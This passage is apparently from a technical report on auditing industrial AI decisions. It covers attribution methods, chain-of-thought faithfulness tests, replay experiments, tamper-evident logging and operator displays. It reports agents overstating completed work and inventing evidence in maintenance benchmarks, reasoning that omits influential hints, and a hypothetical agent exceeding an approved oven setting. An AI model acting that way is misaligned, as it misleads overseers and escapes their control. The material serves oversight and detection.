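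Later studies have not settled which method to trust. *ShaTS* (2025) compares two Shapley-based methods on the same SWaT attacks. Both ranked an attacked pump first, but one gave it 82.1% of the weight and the other only 11.6%. When the target was a valve in the fifth stage, neither method listed it among the leading candidates, and one pointed to the first stage. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), the top three candidates included no attacked component in 10 of the 24 attacks listed. One likely difficulty is that methods such as SHAP often overlook interactions between connected components, according to *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025). *From Graphs to Gradients* tries to correct this by giving the method a graph of the plant's dependencies.

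None of these figures measures how often an attribution is faithful to the model. If a false level reading causes a pump to run dry, the detector may respond to the pump rather than the level sensor. An attribution naming the pump would then be faithful to the model but would send the technician to the wrong place.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the real reasons

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often test its faithfulness by asking the model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

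Chen and colleagues ran this experiment on two models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning mentioned the influential hint in as few as 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts the rates in the same experiment at well under 20%. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but both papers report that the reasoning usually omitted the hint.

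Young extended the test to 12 openly available models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. The average rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone's opinion.

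The grading method also affects the results. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. A plant that stores an agent's final report and discards its chain of thought may therefore lose most of these acknowledgements.

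*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes how much such experiments prove, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right, since a text that omits one influence may describe the others accurately, but the omitted influence may be the one that matters to an auditor. Factory data naturally contain similar hints. If a technician has written "probably the stencil again" in the maintenance log, an agent may adopt the guess and then write a report about paste volumes that doesn't mention the note.

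Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that monitorability, meaning how well overseers can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, decreased from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

### False claims in maintenance tests

An agent's report sometimes cites evidence the agent never received or a step it never completed. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 141 maintenance tasks based on data from chillers and air-handling units in data centres. One task asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use, but the power readings are all zero because the chiller was not running. The correct response is to say that the data are insufficient, since any forecast would be invented.

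Patel and colleagues used software to search 881 agent runs for kinds of failure that existing categories did not cover. The software found 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed, or about 14% of the runs if no run had more than one case. The paper's figure of 23.8% is apparently a share of the newly discovered failures. The paper also mentions agents that passed made-up parameters to tools, but it doesn't count cases of invented evidence separately.

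These rates are weak evidence about current agents, because the tested models date from 2025 or earlier. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the benchmark has grown to 467 tasks and that the best published completion rate was still about 65%, but that score came from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Results also depend heavily on the equipment. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, agents solved nearly all the tasks from one production system but only 26.7% of those about compressor faults on metro trains.

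An auditor can catch many false claims by comparing the agent's report with the log. If the report cites paste-delivery records and the log shows that the search for them failed, the agent invented the evidence. If the agent claims to have opened a work order and the maintenance system has none, the claim is false. Software can make this comparison for every decision.

### Replaying one board defect

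Engineers can replay a case to find out whether an input mattered. They take the stored inputs, remove or alter the evidence the explanation cites, and see whether the output changes.

In the earlier example of board 88213, the inspection software gave joint U7-12 a score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.70. If the heat map is brightest on that joint, an engineer can check it by replacing that part of the stored image with a picture of a good joint and rerunning the model. If the score drops to 0.15, the model depended on that part of the image, but if it only falls to 0.78, the heat map was misleading. Because the vision model is frozen, one run for each version of the image is enough.

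The agent that blamed a blocked stencil opening needs more runs because its answers vary. Suppose the agent reported that it blamed the opening because paste volumes had been falling. The engineer runs the unchanged case and each altered version 30 times each. All values in the table are invented for illustration.

| Version of the case | Runs that blame the stencil | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 27 of 30 (90%) | – |
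| Paste volumes steady instead of falling | 25 of 30 (83%) | −7 points |
| Cleaning note dated that morning instead of three days earlier | 6 of 30 (20%) | −70 points |
| Same documents in a different order | 26 of 30 (87%) | −3 points |

In this example, the explanation is unfaithful. The agent blamed the stencil mainly because nobody had cleaned it for three days, and the paste volumes made little difference. The diagnosis was still correct, since the maintenance technician found the opening partly blocked. But the agent may well blame the stencil again the next time a joint has too little solder and the last cleaning was three days ago, even if the real cause is a bad batch of paste. A plant that checked only outcomes would count this diagnosis as a success and miss the weakness. The last row is a control. If changing the order of the documents had moved the result by 40 points, we could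 conclude little from the other changes.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this procedure on thousands of unexpected behaviours, mostly from ordinary chatbot prompts. In one case, a model misstated the range of numbers that a programming function returns in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. They counted a change to the prompt as effective if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved it by at most 15. By these thresholds, the cleaning note influenced the stencil diagnosis and the paste volumes did not.

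A full investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1 to $2. Factory cases with images and long sensor histories would probably cost more, but a plant could still afford to replay a sample of its decisions and every decision that led to a serious failure. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity cannot yet replace these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three such tools, and none helped it predict which changes would alter the model's behaviour.

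### What replay needs and where it fails

A replay requires the exact version of the model and everything it received: its instructions, the images, the documents as they stood that day, and the responses of the databases it queried. It also requires the same settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. Engineers should run replays on a system with no connection to the production line, because each replay could otherwise create a real work order.

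Random variation limits what a replay can detect. If an agent blames the stencil half the time, chance can shift the result of 30 runs by about 18 percentage points in either direction, so 30 runs can reveal a large influence like the cleaning note but not a small one.

Hosted models are a bigger problem because a plant that uses a language model through a vendor's online service usually has no copy of it, and the vendor may update or withdraw it. Engineers would then be testing a different model from the one that made the decision. They can detect some changes by first replaying the case unaltered, because an agent that no longer blames the stencil at all has changed. But a new version could give the same answer for different reasons. The plant can reduce this risk by running an openly available model on its own computers, or by replaying important cases within days.

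A replay can also give the wrong answer when the model and the settings are right. If the paste volumes and the cleaning note were each enough for the agent to reach its conclusion, removing only one would change nothing, and the engineer might conclude that neither mattered. To rule this out, the engineer has to remove both together. If the engineer deletes the paste volumes from the file, the agent may respond to the gap rather than to the loss of the information, so it's usually better to substitute plausible values. An altered case may also lead the agent to request data that it didn't request the first time, and the log won't contain a response to that request.

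### Whether to keep the stated reasons

Since the AI's stated reasons are often incomplete, a plant could leave them out of its audit records. A fluent paragraph about paste volumes looks like evidence, and an auditor in a hurry may accept it without opening the sensor data. If the paragraph is wrong, the record is worse than one with no explanation, because it leads investigators away from the real cause. Without the explanation, the auditor would have to rely on inputs, actions and outcomes, which the plant can verify.

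The main argument for keeping stated reasons and chains of thought is that they help an investigator decide where to look. An agent may have received forty inputs, too many to replay in every combination. The investigator can start by altering the inputs that the stated reason mentions, and if this changes nothing, the explanation was unfaithful. A chain of thought can also reveal a mistake directly, with a line such as "the paste search failed, so assume the paste is fine". *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* summarises Chen and colleagues as concluding that monitoring a chain of thought can flag undesired behaviour but cannot rule it out. A suspicious line is therefore worth investigating, but finding none is a poor reason to skip an investigation.

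The case for keeping stated reasons is stronger for agents, because a plant that discards an agent's original chain of thought cannot recover it with a rerun. Auditors may mistake this text for evidence, but a plant can reduce that risk by storing it in a separate field, labelled as the model's own account, and by not letting any audit finding rest on it alone. A plant loses much less by discarding a simple detector's heat map, since engineers can produce a new one from the stored image.

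## Keeping the record complete, correctly timed and unaltered

An evidence trail with all the right fields can still mislead an investigator if entries are missing, carry the wrong time or have been changed later. The blackout that hit the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003 is a well-documented case of the first two problems.

### Missing entries

The blackout started in the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report, FirstEnergy's alarm and logging software failed shortly after 14:14. It had stalled on a single alarm, and the data queuing behind that alarm overflowed the software's memory. From then on, no alarms reached the operators' screens or the alarm log, and nothing warned the operators that the alarm system had failed. They took the lack of alarms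 to mean the grid was in order. When a neighbouring company phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy had no log entry for it, and its operator dismissed the neighbour's report. More than an hour passed before anyone in the control room understood that the computers were faulty.

If the log of a circuit-board line has no defect entries between 14:00 and 15:00, the boards may have been good or the logger may have failed. Numbering the entries helps, because a jump from 5,311 to 5,314 shows that two are missing. But if the logger fails after entry 5,311, there is no later number to show the gap. The plant therefore also needs a heartbeat, an entry that the logger writes at fixed intervals even when nothing happens. A separate computer raises an alarm when a heartbeat doesn't arrive.

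The heartbeat should take the same route as real entries. At FirstEnergy, a backup computer took over the stalled software at 14:41 and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main computer, and by 15:08 its diagnostics showed every expected process running, yet the alarms were still frozen. A heartbeat that only confirmed the computer was on would also have shown no problem. A test alarm would have revealed the fault by failing to appear in the alarm log. On the circuit-board line, engineers could give the inspection software a stored picture of a bad joint every hour and check that a detection entry, marked as a test, reaches the log.

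If the network fails, each logger needs to store its entries locally and send them later. If the line makes its 10,000 weekly boards in 80 hours, it produces their 600 GB of images at 7.5 GB an hour, which would fill a 100 GB buffer in about 13 hours. CIP's *CR2.10 Response to audit process failure*, guidance from an open-source project for industrial computers, recommends an alert when the storage for audit logs is nearly full. If the buffer overflows, the logger should discard images before text and record how many it discarded.

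*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents that also covers crashes. When a crashed agent resumes, it must add an entry documenting the gap. In systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the format requires two entries for any action that changes something outside the agent, one before the action to record the authorisation and one after it to record the result. If the power fails between them, the first entry remains and the engineers know to check the oven, whereas a logger that writes only after the action would leave no trace of it.

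### Logging outside the AI's own process

If an agent writes its own log, it can omit or alter an entry without anyone noticing, and a crash can stop both the agent and its logger. For agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, Sharif recommends that an independent component write the entries. This could be a gateway, a program that receives each of the agent's requests, logs it and forwards it. The gateway should sign its entries with its own cryptographic key, which the agent doesn't have.

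A gateway captures all of the agent's actions only if the agent has no other route to the machines. If the agent has a stored password for the maintenance system, it can open work orders that the gateway doesn't record. The plant can check for this by comparing the gateway's entries with the machines' logs. Every change the agent makes to an oven setting in the supervisory system should have a matching gateway entry. The gateway can't record the agent's internal steps, so any chain of thought in the log still comes from the agent.

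### Whether the AI should stop when logging fails

A plant could forbid the AI to act whenever its log isn't working. This simple rule prevents actions that nobody can reconstruct later, and it keeps an intruder from misusing the AI after disabling its log.

Stopping can be dangerous in a running process. After a control room operator reported the alarm problem at 15:42, FirstEnergy's technicians discussed a complete restart of the control system, which the company later learned was the only available cure. They decided against it because the operators considered the grid precarious. The restart might have taken a long time, and until it finished the operators would have had even fewer functions. The soldering oven can have a similar problem on a much smaller scale. If an optimiser stops halfway through a recipe change, some zones have the new temperature and others the old one. If it also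 stops the belt, boards sit in the heat until they burn.

The right response depends on the AI's permission step. A system that only observes or recommends can pause at little risk, since people and PLCs are running the line. One that acts after approval can finish the changes already under way and propose no new ones. A system that acts alone needs a prepared fallback, such as a PLC program that gradually returns the oven to the last approved recipe while an operator takes over. The plant has to test this handover, because an operator who hasn't set the oven by hand for months may be slow to do so. If no safe fallback exists, it may be better to let the AI continue with a minimal local log, but the company should then ask why it gave the AI this much authority.

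### Putting events in order

Suppose the supervisory system logs a command to heat the oven at 14:12:00, but the historian shows the temperature rising from 14:11:30. An investigator might conclude that a faulty heater caused the rise. But if the historian's clock is 45 seconds slow, the rise began at 14:12:15, and the command may have caused it.

Most computers set their clocks over a network with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The computer sends a request at time t1 by its own clock. The time server receives it at t2 and replies at t3, both by the server's clock, and the reply arrives at t4 by the computer's clock. The computer then estimates how far its clock is behind the server's:

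offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

With times of 0, 45, 46 and 11 milliseconds, the offset is (45 + 35) / 2 = 40 milliseconds. The formula assumes that both messages took equally long, here 5 milliseconds each. If the request took 8 milliseconds and the reply 2, the true offset is 37 milliseconds and the estimate is 3 milliseconds too high.

NTP typically keeps clocks within about a millisecond of the server on a quiet local network, and within tens of milliseconds over the internet. The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) uses a similar exchange, but the network hardware records when each message is sent and received, and suitable switches measure how long they delay it. This typically reduces the error to less than a microsecond if the equipment along the route supports PTP.

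The protocol a plant needs depends on how close together its events are. Sharif requires NTP or PTP and an alert if a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. On the example line, a board passes about every 29 seconds, so that limit is strict enough to match boards with oven readings. It is too loose to identify which component a vibration disturbed on a placement machine that sets 20 components a second. It is also too loose for a power grid, where stability problems can develop within a few cycles of the alternating current. North American grids run at 60 cycles a second, so six cycles pass in 100 milliseconds.

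The blackout investigators had to reconstruct a sequence of more than 800 events, most of which happened between 16:06 and 16:12. Many recorders had time-stamped their data, but not all their clocks followed the national standard, and the method of stamping varied between sources. The investigators worked through thousands of data items to establish the order, and published a first timeline of the main events on 12 September, four weeks after the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that synchronised recorders would have made this work significantly faster and easier. It recommended that regulators require recorders that take their time from GPS satellites, which it said were available at a relatively modest cost.

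Even with accurate clocks, the investigators would not have known, for many power stations, whether the reported time of a shutdown was when the generator detected a fault or when it stopped supplying power several seconds later. A plant therefore has to define what each time in its log refers to. For an inspection entry, it could be when the camera took the image, when the model produced its result or when the entry reached the database. Some of the data needed to analyse the blackout had never been collected, and according to the report, parts of the blackout may never be fully explained.

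Plants can also reduce their dependence on clocks. An approval entry that contains a proposal's number must have come after that proposal, whatever the two clocks showed. Sequence numbers preserve the order of one logger's entries when someone corrects its clock.

### Hash chains

Someone with access to the database can change an entry, perhaps to hide a mistake before an audit. A cryptographic hash function makes such changes detectable. It turns a record of any length into a short value called a hash, and changing even one character of the record produces a different hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one.

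In a hash chain, each hash depends on the current record and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with record i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose an agent proposes an oven temperature of 250 °C, the engineer approves only 247 °C, and the agent sets 250 °C anyway. Someone later changes the approval to 250 °C so that the action looks authorised. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

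| Record | Original content | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes 250 °C | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Engineer approves 247 °C (later changed to 250 °C) | 04b9 | 91d0 |
| 3 | Agent sets 250 °C | e52a | 3f68 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at record 2. If the intruder replaces the stored hash of record 2 with 91d0, record 3 no longer matches, because its hash was computed from 04b9. The intruder would have to replace every later hash as well.

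With full access to the database, a program can do that in a few seconds, and the altered chain is then consistent. The auditor can detect the change only with a copy of the last hash, e52a, kept somewhere the intruder can't reach. The outside copy should also include the number of records, so that an auditor can see at once if someone has cut off the end of the chain.

Sharif recommends storing a summary hash of each session in a separate system that accepts new entries but no changes. A compliance team or an outside auditor should run this system, and the plant should compare it with the working database hourly or daily. A time-stamping authority, an organisation that certifies when it received a hash, can provide further evidence. An insider can rewrite only the records made since the plant last sent a hash, so sending one every hour leaves at most an hour of records at risk.

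### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient when a plant wants to prove that one record is genuine. If a customer asks about board 88213, the plant would have to hand over every later record up to the last hash the customer trusts, including records about other customers' boards.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs. For four records a, b, c and d, the software hashes each record, then combines the hashes of a and b into one hash and those of c and d into another. It combines these two into a root hash. To show that c belongs to the set, the plant provides c, the hash of d and the combined hash of a and b. The customer hashes c, combines the result with the other two hashes in order, and checks that the final hash equals the root. The customer must have received the root earlier or from someone independent of the plant.

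This proof took two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the record count adds one more. For 1,048,576 (2^20) records, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The proof shows that a record is in the set but not that the set is complete. The plant therefore still needs sequence numbers to show that it hasn't withheld a second, less favorable record about the same board.

Neither structure shows that a record was true when the logger wrote it. While FirstEnergy's computers were down, the control room's chart printers kept running and drew straight lines at the last valid measurement. Hashing those readings would have preserved false data. It would also preserve readings from a miscalibrated probe or evidence that an agent invented. An auditor can detect these errors only by comparing the record with an independent source.

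### IEC 62443-3-3 and the Internet-Draft

The international standard IEC 62443-3-3 sets security requirements for industrial control systems. iTeh's *IEC 62443-3-3:2013*, a standards catalogue entry, lists five topics for audit logs. OT Academy's *Complete Standard Coverage*, an unofficial overview, numbers the requirements SR 2.8 to SR 2.12.

| Requirement | What it means on the circuit-board line |
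|---|---|
| SR 2.8 Auditable events | The control system can log security-related events, such as a login or a changed setting |
| SR 2.9 Audit storage capacity | The log has enough space |
| SR 2.10 Response to audit processing failures | The system has a planned response when logging fails |
| SR 2.11 Timestamps | Log entries carry a time |
| SR 2.12 Non-repudiation | The plant can show who made a change, so that this person can't credibly deny it |

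A companion standard, IEC 62443-4-2, applies similar requirements to individual components. *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)*, from the electric drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, lists the time, source, category, type, event number and result as the information each log entry needs. The company tells customers to handle these records at the system level, so a plant can't assume that each device keeps its own log. ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment, would modify the companion standard's clauses on all five topics.

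These requirements were written for security, and the event categories that SEW-Eurodrive lists include access control, configuration changes and backups. The categories would cover the command that changed the oven temperature, but they don't mention the images behind an AI's proposal or whether the proposal was right. A plant can use the requirements as a basis for protecting its log, but it needs the decision record for the log's content.

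Sharif's format is closer to what an AI agent needs, but it has much less authority. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The draft has a single author, is dated 19 August 2026, expires in February 2027 and is not an adopted standard. It also contains errors. For example, it describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but that standard covers logging. Plants should therefore check the draft's compliance tables before relying on them.

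The format has two further weaknesses for factories. To protect personal data, it replaces inputs, outputs and command parameters with their hashes. A log in this format would show that the agent used the tool for setting the oven, but not which temperature it chose. The plant therefore has to store the actual values in a separate system for as long as it keeps the log. The format also lets the plant replace a record with a deletion notice that carries the original hash, so the chain still passes verification. This is useful for privacy requests, but an insider could use it to remove an embarrassing record, so auditors should check who authorised each deletion.

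### What storage costs and what selective retention loses

Sharif estimates that a basic text entry takes 500 to 800 bytes, or up to 2,000 with optional fields, and that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day generates about 10 to 20 MB daily. The table below applies similar sizes to the example line. It assumes an 800-byte entry for each of the 10,000 weekly boards and eleven 2,000-byte entries for each of the 200 flagged boards. It also assumes 200 sensor values a second at 16 bytes each, and a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month.

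| What the plant keeps | Per week | Per year | Monthly cost of holding one year's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text entries | 12 MB | 0.6 GB | About 1 cent |
| Sensor values | 0.9 GB | 48 GB | About $1 |
| Images of the 200 flagged boards and 400 random checks | 36 GB | 1.9 TB | About $37 |
| Images of all boards | 600 GB | 31 TB | About $620 |

A second copy doubles these costs, and a plant with twenty such lines would pay about $25,000 a month to hold two copies of a year's images. Keeping only the images of flagged and randomly checked boards would reduce that to about $1,500.

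Keeping only some of the images makes it harder to trace a fault that the AI never flagged. Suppose a new fault affects five boards a week and they all pass inspection. Customers begin to return cracked boards four weeks later, when the plant has shipped 20 bad ones. The random checks cover 400 of the 9,800 passed boards each week, or about 4%, so there is a 43% chance that the plant has no image of any of the 20. Even if it has one or two, it can't search the other boards for the same fault. With all the images, engineers could train a detector on the returned boards and run it on the stored images of all 40,000 boards from those weeks. If the fault is visible in the images, the plant might then recall a few dozen boards instead of a whole month's production.

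A compromise is to keep all images for as long as faults usually take to surface, and only the selected ones after that. Eight weeks of complete images take up 4.8 TB, which would cost about $96 a month to store. Compressing the images would save more, but a detector may score a compressed image differently from the original, so engineers should test this before they delete the originals. The plant can also keep the hashes of all deleted images, which take less than 4 MB a week. If a copy of a deleted image later turns up, the plant can use the hash to prove that it is authentic.

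## What operators are shown and how it affects their judgement

An archive of decision records should keep everything an investigator might want months later, but an operator on shift has no time to read it all. Workers who inspect circuit boards with an AI's help may spend about five seconds on each board, and an engineer approving an oven change may have a minute or two. The display therefore has to leave out most of the record, and what it leaves out affects whether the operator notices when the AI is wrong.

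### What operators need and when

Before approving a change, an operator needs to see the proposal, the evidence for it, its expected effect and the main alternative. For the oven, the display could show a proposal to raise one zone from 245 to 250 °C, the limit of 252 °C, and the fact that four of the last 40 boards had dull joints, with a picture of each. It should also show how old the temperature reading is.

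Power grids already use displays of this kind. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a grid control room, which offers operators several plans for preventing overloaded lines over the next 24 hours and leaves the choice to them. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar case, in which the operator sees a recommendation's predicted effect and the AI's confidence in it, and can accept it, ask for an explanation or try another action in a simulation. A factory can't simply copy this design, because grid operators can often plan hours ahead, while a factory engineer with two minutes may be able to compare two options but not five.

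The evidence also has to use the operator's terms. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, data scientists can interpret attribution scores such as SHAP values, but operators can rarely act on them. An engineer can do little with "zone 5 temperature: 0.45", but she knows what to check if she reads "zone 5 is six degrees cooler than in the last good batch". In Siemens's interviews, service technicians cared most about how certain the AI was, what caused an alarm and whether they could look up the details, but only two of the 36 interviewees were service technicians.

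Practitioners describe similar needs. In a panel discussion reported by the trade publication IIoT World, speakers said a reviewer should immediately see the document, page, version and approval trail behind a recommendation. Otherwise she has to search the documents herself, which removes much of the benefit of using an AI. This is testimony, and two of the three speakers worked for the panel's sponsor, a software company.

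While the AI is acting, the operator has less to decide and needs less information. She needs to know what the AI is doing, what it will do next, how close it is to its limit and how to stop it. One line might be enough: "Zone 5 at 247 °C, rising to 250 °C, ready in 4 minutes. Stop returns it to 245 °C."

At shift handover, the next operator needs to know which AI changes are still in force, which proposals are open, which the previous operator rejected and why, and which sensors are unreliable. IIoT World's *What Makes Industrial AI Trustworthy?* describes how handover worked without AI at a plant run by the chemical company Albemarle. A supervisor with 30 years' experience came in at 5 a.m., spent two hours reading process trends and wrote anything unusual in a notebook. When he and the shift supervisors compared notes, they had often noticed different things, and when they had noticed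 the same anomaly, they often disagreed about what it meant. The account comes from another sponsored panel and gives no figures. It suggests that showing everyone the same data won't produce agreement, so a handover display should include the previous operator's interpretation.

After making a decision, operators need to learn whether the AI was right. The X-ray result for a board may arrive two shifts later, so the system should send it to the operator who made the decision as well as to the archive. Without this feedback, operators can't learn which kinds of alert to trust.

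### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if defects are rare. Suppose 0.5% of boards are defective, and the AI flags 95% of the defective boards and 2% of the good ones. For 20,000 boards, about two weeks' production on the example line, the numbers are as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards | 95 | 5 | 100 |
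| Good boards | 398 | 19,502 | 19,900 |
| Total | 493 | 19,507 | 20,000 |

Only 95 of the 493 alerts, or about 19%, are real. There are 199 times as many good boards as defective ones, so the 2% of good boards that the AI wrongly flags outnumber the real defects. Making the AI sensitive enough to catch every defective board would raise the share of real alerts to only 20%. If it flagged 0.5% of the good boards instead of 2%, the share would rise to 49%.

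An operator who accepts every alert on this line will scrap or rework about four good boards for each bad one. If she gets used to dismissing alerts, she will let real defects through. So she needs evidence for each alert, such as a close-up of the joint next to a picture of a good joint.

The AI's score is a poor substitute for this evidence. A score of 0.81 may not mean an 81% chance of a defect, even though it looks as if it does. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, a study of software that detects AI-written text, warns that a precise-looking number can anchor people's judgement before they examine the work itself. A display could instead show how many past alerts with similar scores proved real, based on the outcomes in the decision records.

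### Recent experiments in control rooms and inspection

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Amazu, Baldissone and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI adviser in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. An earlier version, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), gives the details. The 47 participants worked with or without the adviser in three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, which included failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply and a flood of alarms. The adviser identified the problem and recommended specific control values.

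Participants with the AI reacted faster, followed the operating procedures more accurately and reported a lower workload, but the two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant. The group without AI scored higher on overall performance, though Abbas and colleagues define this score in two ways, so it's hard to interpret. During the flood of alarms, participants with AI had trouble recovering the plant and following the recommendations precisely. Abbas and colleagues claim in the abstract that the AI improved situation awareness (understanding what is happening and what will happen next), but in the results section they report lower awareness with the AI. The clearest benefits are therefore speed and a lower workload.

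A lower workload may not be a benefit for someone supervising the AI. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 41 participants and found significantly smaller pupils in those with AI support, which they interpreted as lower mental effort. Differences in heart rate, skin temperature and sweating were not significant. Abbas and colleagues also found smaller pupils, and suggest that people with the AI may have found the task less demanding or less engaging. Lower engagement would be the concern for supervision, because an operator can still catch a mistake while relaxed but probably not after they have stopped paying attention.

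In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people judged explanations of AI verdicts on industrial inspection images, giving 582 responses about three systems. The study counted an explanation as misleading if a participant found it helpful but reached the wrong conclusion about the AI's verdict. Anomaly-OV, which describes faults in fluent text, scored slightly better on helpfulness but was considerably more likely to mislead. The comparison favoured the system that the study proposed, and the participants worked online, not on a production line. Still, a plant that chose its display by asking operators which one they liked could easily choose one that misleads them more often.

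### Heat maps in a Siemens factory

The best evidence from a real factory is an older experiment, which Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues ran in 2021 at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, and reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). They analysed the work of 48 employees, who each had 35 minutes to judge 200 images of circuit boards. All of them saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of suspected defects. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of defective boards the workers rejected and the share of good boards they approved.

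| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

The heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points without slowing workers down. In the published version by Senoner and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval is 3.3 to 12.0 points, so the true gain could be modest. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone because they sometimes overruled it when it was right. Workers who saw heat maps did slightly better than the AI alone.

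The test was easier than factory work in that defects were common, at 28 of the 200 boards (14%). The published rates imply that the AI missed two of them and raised three false alarms, so 26 of its 29 alerts were real. At a defect rate of 0.5%, only about 21% of the same AI's alerts would be real. The experiment can't show whether workers would still examine the heat maps carefully after a morning of false alarms. The figures for overruling wrong verdicts are also based on only about five images per worker.

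A heat map also gives the worker less information than it may appear to. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of how people understand such displays, includes a circuit-board example whose caption warns that the map shows where the AI found an anomaly, but not why it occurred or what type of defect it is. The location may be enough to decide whether to reject a board, but it isn't enough to decide whether to clean the printer.

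### Trust, automation bias and lost skill

Lee and See argue in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, rather than simply more trust. Operators who trust a system too much accept wrong advice, and those who trust it too little ignore good advice. Trust should also be specific to each task. If an inspection AI finds nearly all missing components but only 70% of unmelted joints, the operator should check the joints more carefully. Lee and See recommend showing people how a system has performed, how it works and what it was designed to do.

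Trust affects how readily people accept AI advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants reported their trust after each piece of AI advice. Trust levels correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how readily people accepted the next piece. People with very low trust rejected too much good advice, and those with very high trust accepted too much bad advice. The correlations compare averages for each level of trust, so they overstate how well trust predicts a single person's next decision.

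Automation bias can lead an operator to follow wrong advice or to overlook a fault because the AI didn't flag it. The second error matters on the circuit-board line because the five defective boards the AI missed are among more than 19,000 good ones.

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how strong the bias can be. According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The most experienced readers' accuracy also fell, but less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is high, so the size of the effect may differ with a real product. The same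 pattern of early success followed by errors could easily occur in a factory, for instance if the solder paste changes after a detector has worked well for months.

Operators may also lose experience as the AI takes over more of the work. Bainbridge made this argument about earlier automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and skills fade without use. When the operator does have to take control, the situation is unusual and she needs more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most investment in training. For the oven, each engineer could set the temperatures by hand for one batch a week or practise on a simulator.

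*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* tested different levels of AI support for production lines. It reports that more automation reduced operators' workload but weakened their ability to respond quickly and accurately to unusual situations. Its abstract gives no numbers.

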